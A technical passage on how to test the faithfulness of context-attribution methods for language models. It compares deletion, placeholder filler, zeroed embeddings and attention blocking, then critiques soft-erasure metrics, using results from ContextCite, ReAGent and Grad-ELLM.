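Besides choosing which probability to track, the tester must choose how to remove text from the context. The simplest option is to delete the text and close the gap. The tester can also replace it with filler, set its embeddings to zero, or leave it in place and block the model's attention to it. All four methods remove the content, but they differ in how they affect the length of the input, the position of the remaining text, and the model's distribution of attention.

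### How a token draws on earlier text

A decoder model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token $m$, the model multiplies its query by the key of each token $n$ up to and including $m$. It turns the resulting scores into weights and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$s_{mn} = \frac{q_m \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{mn} = \frac{e^{s_{mn}}}{\sum_{j \le m} e^{s_{mj}}}, \qquad \text{output}_m = \sum_{n \le m} w_{mn} v_n$$

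where $d$ is the length of the lists. The weights always add up to 1, so if one token loses weight, others gain it. The model repeats this in dozens of layers, with several sets of queries, keys and values (called heads) in each. Information from a passage can therefore reach the answer directly, or through tokens in between that picked it up in an earlier layer.

### Deletion and rotary encoding

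In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source by deleting its tokens. They call this a design choice and mention replacing the tokens with a placeholder as an alternative. Deletion removes the content completely, because the source is absent from every layer and later tokens can't carry information from it. But it also shifts all later tokens to earlier positions.

The effect of this move depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned list of numbers for "first position", "second position" and so on to each token, so deleting 500 tokens changes the input at every later position. Llama, Mistral and many other models use rotary encoding instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by $\theta$ per token, the query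 at position $m$ turns by $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$. The pair then contributes

$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(\phi + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

to the product of query and key, where $\phi$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. Only $m-n$ appears in the formula, so the encoding conveys how far apart two tokens are but not where they are in the text. Some pairs rotate by a full radian per token, and others by a tiny fraction of that.

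Suppose a context has eight passages of 500 tokens each, followed by the question, and the evidence for the answer is in passage 3.

| | Evidence occupies tokens | Question starts at token | From the end of the evidence to the question | Place of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 1,001–1,500 | 4,001 | 2,500 tokens | third of eight |
| Passage 5 deleted | 1,001–1,500 | 3,501 | 2,000 tokens | third of seven |
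| Passage 1 deleted | 501–1,000 | 3,501 | 2,500 tokens | second of seven |
| Either one blocked, or replaced at equal length | 1,001–1,500 | 4,001 | 2,500 tokens | third of eight |

Deleting passage 5 brings the evidence 500 tokens closer to the question. For a pair that rotates by 0.001 radians per token and starts with $\phi = 0$, the cosine changes from −0.80 to −0.42. For a pair that rotates ten times more slowly, it changes only from 0.97 to 0.98. The overall change in attention depends on which pairs a head relies on. If the probability of the answer also changes, the tester will attribute that change to passage 5, although the shorter distance may have caused it.

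With rotary encoding, deleting passage 1 moves the remaining passages, the question and the response closer to the text before it, such as the instructions, but doesn't change their distances from one another. But the evidence now has one passage before it instead of two, so its tokens spread their attention over less text.

Deleting passage 3, the evidence, also moves passages 1 and 2 closer to the question, so the measured drop includes any effect of that move.

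### Why position can matter in its own right

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the document was near the beginning or end of the list. In the worst case, with 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than the 56.1% it achieved with no documents. These models are several generations old, so a tester should measure the effect on the model being tested instead of assuming it. Where the effect exists, deleting an irrelevant passage can change accuracy by moving the evidence to a better or worse position.

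Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested deletion on HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages and most of the others are distractors. Models answered substantially better when they received only the two relevant passages, and deleting passages with low attribution scores also improved the answers. The experiment does not show whether this was because the model had fewer distractions, the input was shorter or the evidence was in a better place. In an erasure test, removing an irrelevant passage can therefore have an effect even though the answer contains nothing from it.

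Xiao and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models give the first few tokens of an input a large share of their attention, regardless of their content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no other token is useful to the head, the weight goes to the first tokens. When Xiao and colleagues dropped these tokens from the model's memory to save space, its predictions became much worse, and keeping just four of them was enough to prevent this. If the first tokens hold 60% of an answer token's attention and the tester blocks that token's access to them, the other weights grow by a factor of 2.5, although the remaining text hasn't changed. The tester should therefore leave the start-of-text marker and the first few words of the prompt intact.

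Position may influence what a model writes. *Elastic-dLLM* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which start from a response full of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. When the last block of the response received different rotary positions, its content shifted toward what belonged at those positions. The final position also signaled that the text should end. These results support the idea but don't show how strong the effect is in decoder models, which work differently.

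Deletion can also break references within the text. Deleting passage 5 from a set of numbered passages leaves a jump from 4 to 6, and a phrase such as "the method described above" may no longer refer to anything. Renumbering the passages can be worse. Suppose the original response cites its evidence as "[3]", and that passage becomes number 2 when passage 1 is deleted. Forced scoring still measures the probability of "[3]", which is now the wrong label. If that token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the response log-probability drops by 2.89 even though no evidence was removed. It's safer to keep the original numbers and accept the jump.

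### Placeholders and end-of-sequence tokens

Filler preserves every position only if it has as many tokens as the text it replaces. Replacing a 500-token passage with "[removed]" shifts the later text almost as much as deleting the passage does. Even when the lengths match, later tokens can attend to the filler, which has its own keys and values.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces single words with a mask token and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The claim is hard to accept for decoder models, most of which were trained without a mask token. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) rejected masks for decoder models because they found that masking produces degenerate output.

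Walker and Ewetz replace erased text with the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a document in decoder models' training data. If 500 of these tokens replace passage 5, which is irrelevant to the question, the model may treat the evidence in passage 3 as part of an earlier, unrelated document and rely on it less. Erasing passage 5 would then make the answer less likely.

Walker and Ewetz's results suggest, as a rough check, that an attribution method gains little from using the same filler as the deletion test. Their simplest method scores each sentence by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens, while another method, ReAGent, uses plausible words suggested by a second language model. They evaluated both with the same deletion test, which used end-of-sequence tokens. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the areas under the deletion curve differed by at most 0.017, on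 scores between about 0.19 and 0.36, and neither method was consistently better. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether a test with different filler would have ranked them in the same order.

### Zeroed embeddings

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding, which the tester can set to zero. The token itself stays in the sequence, so all positions stay the same. In the first layer of a Llama-style model, a zero embedding gives a zero query, key and value, because the model adds no constants when it computes them. The erased token then passes on no content.

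A zeroed token still takes up attention. Its score with every later token is 0, and $e^0$ is 1, so it takes weight from the other tokens while contributing nothing. Its own query is also zero, so it attends equally to every token up to and including itself. It collects the average of their values and is no longer zero in the second layer. If the tester zeroes passage 5, none of its text remains, but each of its 500 positions will carry a blurred average of passages 1 to 4, including the evidence. The question's tokens can attend to these averages, which were not in the original context.

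### Blocking attention in every layer

To block a source, the tester sets its attention scores to minus infinity for every later token, in every layer and head. The weights on the source become zero, and the other weights grow to make up the difference. Later passages, the question and the response cannot draw on the source directly or through the tokens in between, since those tokens have no information from it either. The rest of the computation is the same as if the tester had deleted the source and kept the other tokens' original position numbers.

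With rotary encoding, blocking and deletion are therefore equivalent, apart from rounding, when nothing precedes the source. Otherwise, they differ only because deletion shortens the distances between tokens before the source and tokens after it. In the example, blocking passage 5 keeps the evidence 2,500 tokens from the question. But even a perfect block does not hold everything else constant, because later tokens spread their attention over less text.

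*Learning to Attribute with Attention* removes text by masking attention across all layers and heads, whereas *ContextCite* deletes it, so the top-k drops reported in the two papers are not directly comparable. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, define a token's leave-one-out value by deleting the token, but in their experiments they fade it out by masking attention scores. They note that there is no consensus on how to implement this fading, and that their method's accuracy guarantee does not hold for every implementation.

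Details of the implementation matter. The appendix of *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes the procedure as setting attention scores to zero. Taken literally, this would not block anything, since a score of zero still yields a positive weight. The main text makes clear that the intention is to ignore the tokens, but someone who follows the appendix could easily get it wrong. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and −1, and the tester wants to erase the middle one:

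| What the tester does | Weight on the token before | Weight on the erased token | Weight on the token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Sets its score to minus infinity | 95.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Sets its score to zero | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Sets its weight to zero without rescaling | 70.5% | 0% | 3.5% |

Only the second row is a proper block. In the last row, the weights add up to 74%, so the token receives a weaker signal overall than it ever did in training. Another common problem is software that numbers positions by counting only the unmasked tokens. This closes the gap without warning and turns the block back into a deletion, so the tester should set the position numbers explicitly.

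### Blocking attention only from the answer

If a tester processes the context once and then blocks only the answer tokens' attention to the source, the tokens in between still contain whatever information they took from it. In the example, the 2,500 tokens of passages 4 to 8 and the tokens of the question could all attend to the evidence before the answer began.

As a simplified example, suppose the evidence carries one unit of information. In one layer, a question token gives the evidence a weight of 0.5 and receives half a unit. In the next layer, an answer token gives the evidence a weight of 0.3, the question token 0.4 and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.3. The answer token receives 0.3 units directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through the question token, for a total of 0.5. If the tester blocks only the answer token's attention to the evidence, its other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.7,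 and it still receives about 0.29 units through the question token, more than half of the original total. If the tester blocks attention to the evidence from all later tokens, the answer token receives none of the information.

*KVEraser* (2026) describes the same problem for software that tries to erase text the model has already processed. The stored keys and values of tokens before the erased span remain valid, but those of all later tokens are "contaminated" by it. The exact solution is to reprocess everything after the span.

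Blocking attention from a single token can measure how much that token depends directly on an earlier unit of text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this by setting the target token's attention to the unit to zero and rescaling the other weights. A low score would not mean that the unit had no influence, because the influence may have passed through other tokens.

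### Recomputed and frozen attention

Zeroing a token can change the output because the token's content is gone or because the model's attention weights change. Huang and Chan try to separate these causes with two versions of their test, which zeroes embeddings at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores. In the version they call dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention from the damaged input. The fixed-routing version reuses the attention weights from the original run, so mainly the values change. Rotary encoding acts only through the attention weights, so reusing them also keeps the influence of position constant.

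Freezing attention also leaks information about the erased text, because the model computed the attention weights while that text was still present. Suppose the heading "Opening date" directs the model's attention to "1932". If the tester zeroes the heading but keeps the old weights, the answer token will still attend to "1932", and the heading will appear unimportant. The frozen version therefore measures how much a token's content contributes under the original attention weights, not what would have happened without the token.

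Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using five datasets. With recomputed attention, their method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520 (higher is better). With frozen attention, it ranked first on one model, at 0.664, and seventh out of nine on the other, at 0.500. They conclude that no method clearly dominates with frozen attention.

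Some of these averages depend heavily on a single dataset. Without the yes/no questions of BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average of 0.919 falls to 0.55 and it drops to fourth place. Without the short film reviews of SST-2, its average of 0.664 falls to 0.56 and it drops to sixth. Random scores also did very well on these two datasets, with 1.888 on BoolQ and 1.031 on SST-2, so the high values there mostly reflect how easily any damage to the input changes the model's output.

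Sufficiency was more stable. With frozen attention, the same three gradient methods ranked in the top three on both models, but with recomputed attention only one of them did. Huang and Chan also observe that several methods consistently beat raw attention weights in the frozen version, which indicates that some tokens receive high attention but have little effect on the output.

The comparison with random scores is perhaps more informative than the ranking. With recomputed attention, random scores had higher average comprehensiveness than three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. With frozen attention, they beat only one method on each model. A likely reason is that, when attention is recomputed, zeroing any tokens disrupts it across the whole input, which hides differences between good and bad explanations.

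### How much the choice changes the result

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a faithfulness verdict can depend on the way text is removed. They tested seven decoder models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts, which preserves the length. They compared these top-scoring tokens with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level.

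| Model, task and attribution method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, same task, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, the most extreme case, an explanation that looks clearly faithful under deletion is worse than chance under replacement. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts. But in 5 of the 28 comparisons that used attention scores, the choice between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55% mark that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long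 review leaves a badly degraded text, whereas replacement keeps the review's natural length.

Position cannot explain all of this, because replacement also adds new words that may be associated with a different label. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words typical of a label but acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem. They also cut every text at 512 tokens, so their longest review is about as long as one passage in the example above.

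No one appears to have measured how much deleting a passage from a long context differs from blocking attention to it. A tester with access to a model's internals can measure the difference for that model by running both methods on the same contexts, and should report both results if they disagree.

Deletion is still the right choice for some questions. For example, a company may want to know what its system would have answered if the search had not returned a certain document. The context would then have been shorter, so any effect of the new positions belongs in the result. A method that keeps the remaining text in its original positions is better for finding out what information the model used from the document.

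### Controls for length and position

Replacing a passage with neutral text of equal length allows the tester to split the effect of deletion into two parts. Let $L$ be the response log-probability:

$$L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{deleted}} = (L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{neutral}}) + (L_{\text{neutral}} - L_{\text{deleted}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content while the length and positions stay the same. The second is the effect of then removing the neutral text and closing the gap. With invented numbers for the eight-passage context, the result might be:

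| Passage | Drop when deleted | Drop when replaced | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the evidence) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 (irrelevant) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Deleting passage 5 would give it a noticeable score, but nearly all of that score would come from the change in length and position. The accuracy of this split depends on the neutral text. An unrelated paragraph or a meaningless string may itself affect the model's output, so the tester should average over several replacements.

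Another control is to delete spans of the same length that are irrelevant to the answer. If deleting irrelevant passages changes the log-probability by up to 0.6 in either direction, a drop of 0.5 for another passage is no evidence that the model used it. The spans should come from different places, because deleting text before the evidence changes different distances than deleting text after it. Walker and Ewetz inserted "Unrelated sentence." into math problems as a distractor, which guarantees that the span is irrelevant. However, such an obvious distractor is probably easier to ignore than a real passage on a related subject.

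Basu and Chakraborty applied ERASER's measures to the written reasoning steps of ten large models and found that comparing the results with random removals of the same size can reverse the verdict. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, which looks excellent, but the explanation scored higher than only 19% of the random removals. Almost any removal would have had a large effect. The two approaches disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only ERASER's verdict was positive.

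Shuffling the passages changes their order but keeps the content and total length the same. In the example, the tester can move the evidence through all eight places and score the original response each time. If the log-probability hardly changes, the small shifts in position caused by deletion are unlikely to matter much. If it varies by several units, the tester should repeat the erasure test in several orders and average the scores. Shuffling is unsuitable for passages that refer to each other or tell a story in sequence, because reordering them changes the meaning. It also can't reveal an effect of length, since the length stays fixed.

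## Tests that mask individual tokens

Deleting, blocking or replacing a token treats it as either present or absent, so the tester has to decide how many of the highest-scoring tokens to remove. The result depends only on which tokens fall above that cutoff. If two attribution methods select the same top two words but rank them in opposite orders, removing both words gives both methods the same comprehensiveness score.

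### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras avoid the cutoff by damaging every token to a degree that depends on its score. Let $x_i$ be the vector of numbers that represents token $i$ and $s_i$ its attribution score, between 0 and 1. The damaged vector is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad \text{each element of } e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and each element of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. The tester sets $q_i = s_i$ to measure sufficiency, which leaves important tokens mostly intact, and $q_i = 1 - s_i$ to measure comprehensiveness, which removes the most from important tokens. If a token's vector has 4,000 elements and $s_i = 0.8$, about 3,200 elements remain in the sufficiency test and about 800 in the comprehensiveness test.

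Let $D(X')$ be the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the model reads the damaged text $X'$, with any rise counted as zero. Let $D_0$ be the fall when every vector is zero. The two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS (the N stands for "normalized"), are then

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(X'_{\text{remove}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(X'_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both Soft-NC and Soft-NS, whereas lower is better for ERASER's sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.94 on the intact text and 0.50 on an all-zero input, so $D_0$ is 0.44. If damaging the important tokens lowers the probability to 0.61, a drop of 0.33, Soft-NC is 0.33/0.44 = 0.75. If damaging the unimportant tokens lowers it to 0.83, a drop of 0.11, Soft-NS is 1 − 0.11/0.44 = 0.75.

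It is hard to say how much information this kind of damage removes. A vector that keeps a random tenth of its elements still has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with the original if the elements are of similar size. Two unrelated random vectors with the same number of elements would have a similarity near zero. The model may therefore still recognize a word whose vector has lost 90% of its elements.

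Zhao and Aletras judged the measures by how often they rated a real attribution method's scores above random scores for the same text. They used five attribution methods and four classification datasets, with BERT and two similar models. Soft-NC rated the real scores higher in 52.9% of pairs and Soft-NS in 46.2%, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% for the corresponding measures with hard erasure. Soft erasure was an improvement, but only Soft-NC exceeded the 50% expected by chance. The low rates could be due to poor measures or to attribution methods that are often no better than random, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

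### ReAGent and generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the measures to decoder models. They first tried treating each generated token as a label, but damaging the input often reduced the token's probability almost to zero, so the fall was about the same for every method. They therefore replaced the fall in probability with the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions for the intact and the damaged text. With $H_t(X')$ for this distance at position $t$ and $H_t(0)$ for the distance when every vector is zero, the measures become

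$$\text{Soft-NC}_t = \frac{H_t(X'_{\text{remove}})}{H_t(0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS}_t = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H_t(0) - H_t(X'_{\text{keep}})\big)}{H_t(0)}$$

Soft-NS always lies between 0 and 1, but Soft-NC can exceed 1 because partly damaged text sometimes changes the prediction more than an all-zero input does.

Zhao and Shan used these measures to test an attribution method, also called ReAGent. The method starts with random scores, replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words suggested by RoBERTa (an encoder model), and measures how much the probability of the target token falls. If the probability falls, the method raises the replaced tokens' scores and lowers the others. It repeats this until it can replace most of the low-scoring tokens and still find the target among the model's top few predictions. Finally, it rescales the scores to add up to 1.

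The experiments used three GPT models (354 million, 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters) and three OPT models (350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion). These models are now mainly of historical interest. The prompts were short, averaging 35 to 50 tokens, and came from three tasks. In LongRA, the prompt contains one word of a pair, such as "Japan", then an irrelevant sentence, then text that leads the model to write the other word, "Tokyo". TellMeWhy asks why a character in a short story did something. The third task is to continue a Wikipedia biography.

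Zhao and Shan report the logarithm of each method's result divided by the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random. These are the averages over the six models:

| | Soft-NC: LongRA | Soft-NC: TellMeWhy | Soft-NC: biographies | Soft-NS: LongRA | Soft-NS: TellMeWhy | Soft-NS: biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
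| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an input of zeros to the real input. ReAGent has the highest average in every column, although the study's detailed results give 3.49 for TellMeWhy instead of 4.50. ReAGent was the only method that consistently beat random scores. For the seven older methods, about 70% of the Soft-NS results did not differ significantly from random.

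ReAGent's lead on Soft-NC is suspiciously large. If the logarithm is natural, 5.40 means that ReAGent's scores had about 220 times the effect of random ones. For a single input, $H_t(0)$ cancels out of this ratio, and a Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so the random scores must have moved the prediction by less than 0.005. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages, but it suggests that the random scores left the text almost intact.

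How the scores are spread over the text could explain this. Scores that add up to 1 over 36 tokens average 0.028, so if they are spread evenly, each token loses about 3% of its elements and the model's output hardly changes. A token that holds nearly all of the score loses nearly all of its elements. Concentrated scores could therefore beat evenly spread ones without being especially accurate. A variant of ReAGent that used random replacement words took thousands of steps instead of a few hundred and had higher Soft-NC on all six models. Each step adds to the running scores, so longer runs may concentrate the scores further, but may also make them more accurate.

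A fairer baseline would shuffle the method's own scores among the tokens. This keeps the total and concentration of the scores the same and changes only which tokens receive the high scores.

Zhao and Shan also ran a check on LongRA, where the relevant clue was known. They took each method's highest-scoring tokens for the smallest GPT model and looked for the first word of the pair. ReAGent did well on this check but lost its large lead. Its selection included the word in 93% of cases, compared with 98.7% for integrated gradients, and avoided the irrelevant sentence in 71%, compared with 74.5% for last-layer attention.

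### Higher scores keep more words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, object that soft erasure is unfair to methods with low scores. If the scores average 0.1, the sufficiency test keeps a tenth of the text. If they average 0.4, it keeps four tenths, and the model has more to work with even if the scores are poor. For $m$ tokens, the expected number kept is simply the sum of the scores:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

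They show the effect on the IMDb film reviews with a Llama model:

| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

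Value Zeroing blanks out a token inside the model and measures the effect on the output. DeepLIFT compares the model's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, and saliency uses the plain gradient. Random scores beat all of these on Soft-NS, and the obvious reason is that they keep 80 words while DeepLIFT keeps 20. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, does slightly better with 62 words than random scores do with 80, so at least some of its result must come from choosing better words.

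The evidence is weaker for Soft-NC. With this metric, a higher sum removes more words, which should also raise the result. But removing 80 random words had no more effect than removing about 20 chosen ones, and all the effects were tiny. A long review probably repeats its opinion often enough that it is still clear after either removal.

The same bias may have affected the original soft erasure experiments. When Zhao and Aletras tested a news report about a softball game with hard erasure, integrated gradients and random scores performed almost the same on comprehensiveness, at 0.186 and 0.194. With soft erasure, integrated gradients scored 0.997 on comprehensiveness and 0.962 on sufficiency, while random scores got 0.003 and 0.315. They attribute the larger gap to soft erasure taking all the tokens into account. But a method that gives tokens higher importance scores overall would also do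 better on both tests, because it removes more text in the comprehensiveness test and keeps more in the sufficiency test.

Recent papers still use these measures. *Noiser* (2025) applies the element-by-element version to large language models, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses Soft-NC and Soft-NS as main evidence for a new attribution method, alongside five other measures. To interpret such results, readers need to know how much text each method's scores kept.

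### Keeping the same share of words

Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising every score to a power. For a target share $\pi$, they solve

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

for $\alpha$ and use $s_i^{\alpha}$ in place of $s_i$. A power above 1 lowers the scores, and a power below 1 raises them. The ranking stays the same.

Suppose a classifier reads "The acting was truly superb" and relies only on "superb". An accurate method gives low scores that add up to 1, while the random scores add up to 3. The target is to keep two of the five words, so $\pi$ is 0.4.

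| | The | acting | was | truly | superb | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate method | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Random scores | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Accurate method, corrected ($\alpha$ = 0.51) | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Random scores, corrected ($\alpha$ = 1.88) | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 2.0 |

Before the correction, "superb" is kept with probability 0.60 under the random scores and 0.50 under the accurate scores, so the random scores do better on the sufficiency test. After the correction, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.70, and the accurate scores do better. These are also the probabilities of removing "superb" in the comprehensiveness test, so that result reverses too.

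No single value of $\pi$ is obviously right, so Huang and Chan repeat the test at 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random masks at each. They plot the results against $\pi$ and report the area under the curve.

After the correction, the test no longer evaluates the scores as the method reported them. For example, if one method's scores are the squares of another's, the correction makes the two identical. A user who sees one word highlighted at 0.9 and another at 0.5 therefore can't use the test to check whether that gap is right. Scores of exactly zero are also a problem because they stay zero at any power. If 30% of the tokens have a score of zero, no power can bring the share above 70%.

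Huang and Chan also depart from the original erasure by making one random draw per token, so each token is either left intact or zeroed entirely, and only the choice of tokens is soft. This loses the protection against unfamiliar input that Zhao and Aletras wanted from partial damage.

### Results for Llama and Mistral

Grad-ELLM, the attribution method, combines gradients with attention. In each layer, it scores token $i$ as

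$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is element $c$ of the token's value vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that element of the attention layer's output, and $\lambda_i$ is a loosened attention weight. The loosening rescales the query-key products to lie between 0 and 1, which spreads the weight over more tokens than ordinary attention does. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

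Huang and Chan have released two versions of their results, with different figures for the main comparison. Both use Llama and Mistral models and the same five datasets: IMDb, the shorter film reviews of SST-2, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, TellMeWhy and Wikipedia biographies. The version titled *Grad-ELLM* gives these averages after the correction:

| | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
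|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Best of seven other methods | 0.339 | 0.974 | 0.348 | 0.405 |

Random scores beat all seven established methods on comprehensiveness for both models, and on Mistral they beat Grad-ELLM as well. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's attention design makes it rely on many tokens at once, so masking scattered tokens disrupts its output more.

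The other version, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, does not support this. In that version, Grad-ELLM scores best on comprehensiveness for both models, and random scores no longer beat most of the other methods. On sufficiency, no method is consistently best, and most beat random scores only when the test keeps more than half of the words. This is a serious limitation because people usually want an explanation to identify a small part of the text.

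One known difference between the versions is the number of layers that Grad-ELLM combines. One version used 32 by default. In the other, Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and, for each dataset and model, chose the number that scored best on the same measures they report. This tuning gives their method an advantage over competitors without such a setting. The difference in layers cannot explain why the results for random scores changed, because random scores don't use the model's layers.

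### Comprehensiveness without BoolQ

In the version where Grad-ELLM leads on both models, its lead for Llama 3.1 8B depends on BoolQ, where the results run from about 1.6 to 2.4, far above those for the other datasets. The table extends the comparison to Mistral 7B and to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Model | Grad-ELLM, all five datasets | Grad-ELLM, without BoolQ | Best method without BoolQ |
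|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.919 (first) | 0.550 (fourth) | Value Zeroing, 0.568 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.520 (first) | 0.526 (second) | Value Zeroing, 0.528 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.420 (first) | 0.392 (second) | Attention, 0.402 |

Grad-ELLM loses first place on all three models. The gaps are too small to show that Value Zeroing or attention is better, but the results no longer support a clear winner.

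BoolQ has so much influence because Soft-NC is a ratio. An average of 2.4 means partly erased text moved the prediction more than twice as far as an input of zeros did. Since the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, the zeros must typically have moved it by less than about 0.42. Even with no information, the model has to answer "true" or "false", and it may still favor the answer it gave before. If the zeros move the prediction by 0.05 and partly erased text moves it by 0.50, the ratio is 10, and that one question adds as much to the average as twenty questions with a ratio of 0.5. A tester can avoid this by reporting the Hellinger distances instead, or by ranking the methods within each dataset before averaging.

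On the 70-billion-parameter model, sufficiency separated the attribution methods from random scores much more clearly than comprehensiveness did. All seven methods averaged between 0.590 and 0.619 on sufficiency, compared with 0.510 for random scores. Attention ranked first and Grad-ELLM fifth. On comprehensiveness, random scores averaged 0.377 and beat three of the seven methods. On BoolQ, only Grad-ELLM did better than random.

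### Comparison with removing whole tokens in order

Huang and Chan also ran deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time, much as Petsiuk and colleagues did with pixels, but plotted how often the predicted label differed from the original instead of the label's probability. A larger area under the curve is therefore better for deletion, and a smaller area is better for insertion.

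| | Llama: deletion | Llama: insertion | Mistral: deletion | Mistral: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

Here random scores are last in three of the four columns and second to last in the other. ReAGent, which had a large lead in its own study, is close to random in all four. The models and tasks differ, and most film reviews are much longer than ReAGent's original prompts, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, the result gives little reason to expect ReAGent's lead to hold for newer models and longer texts.

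Grad-ELLM ranks in the middle on deletion and below most gradient methods on insertion. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense scores, since a little noise changes the order of tokens when many have similar scores. They consider soft erasure a better test of the whole distribution of scores. Which test is appropriate depends on how people will use the explanation. If an interface highlights only the top five words, the ranking determines which words the user sees, so noise that changes it is a real fault.

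Random scores do well on soft comprehensiveness, which should not happen with a measure of faithfulness. Random masks damage the entire text, including the instructions and the words that hold sentences together, while scores that focus on one phrase leave the other sentences readable. Soft-NC may therefore partly measure how badly the text is broken up, and the Hellinger distance counts any resulting change in the prediction, whether or not it concerns the answer.

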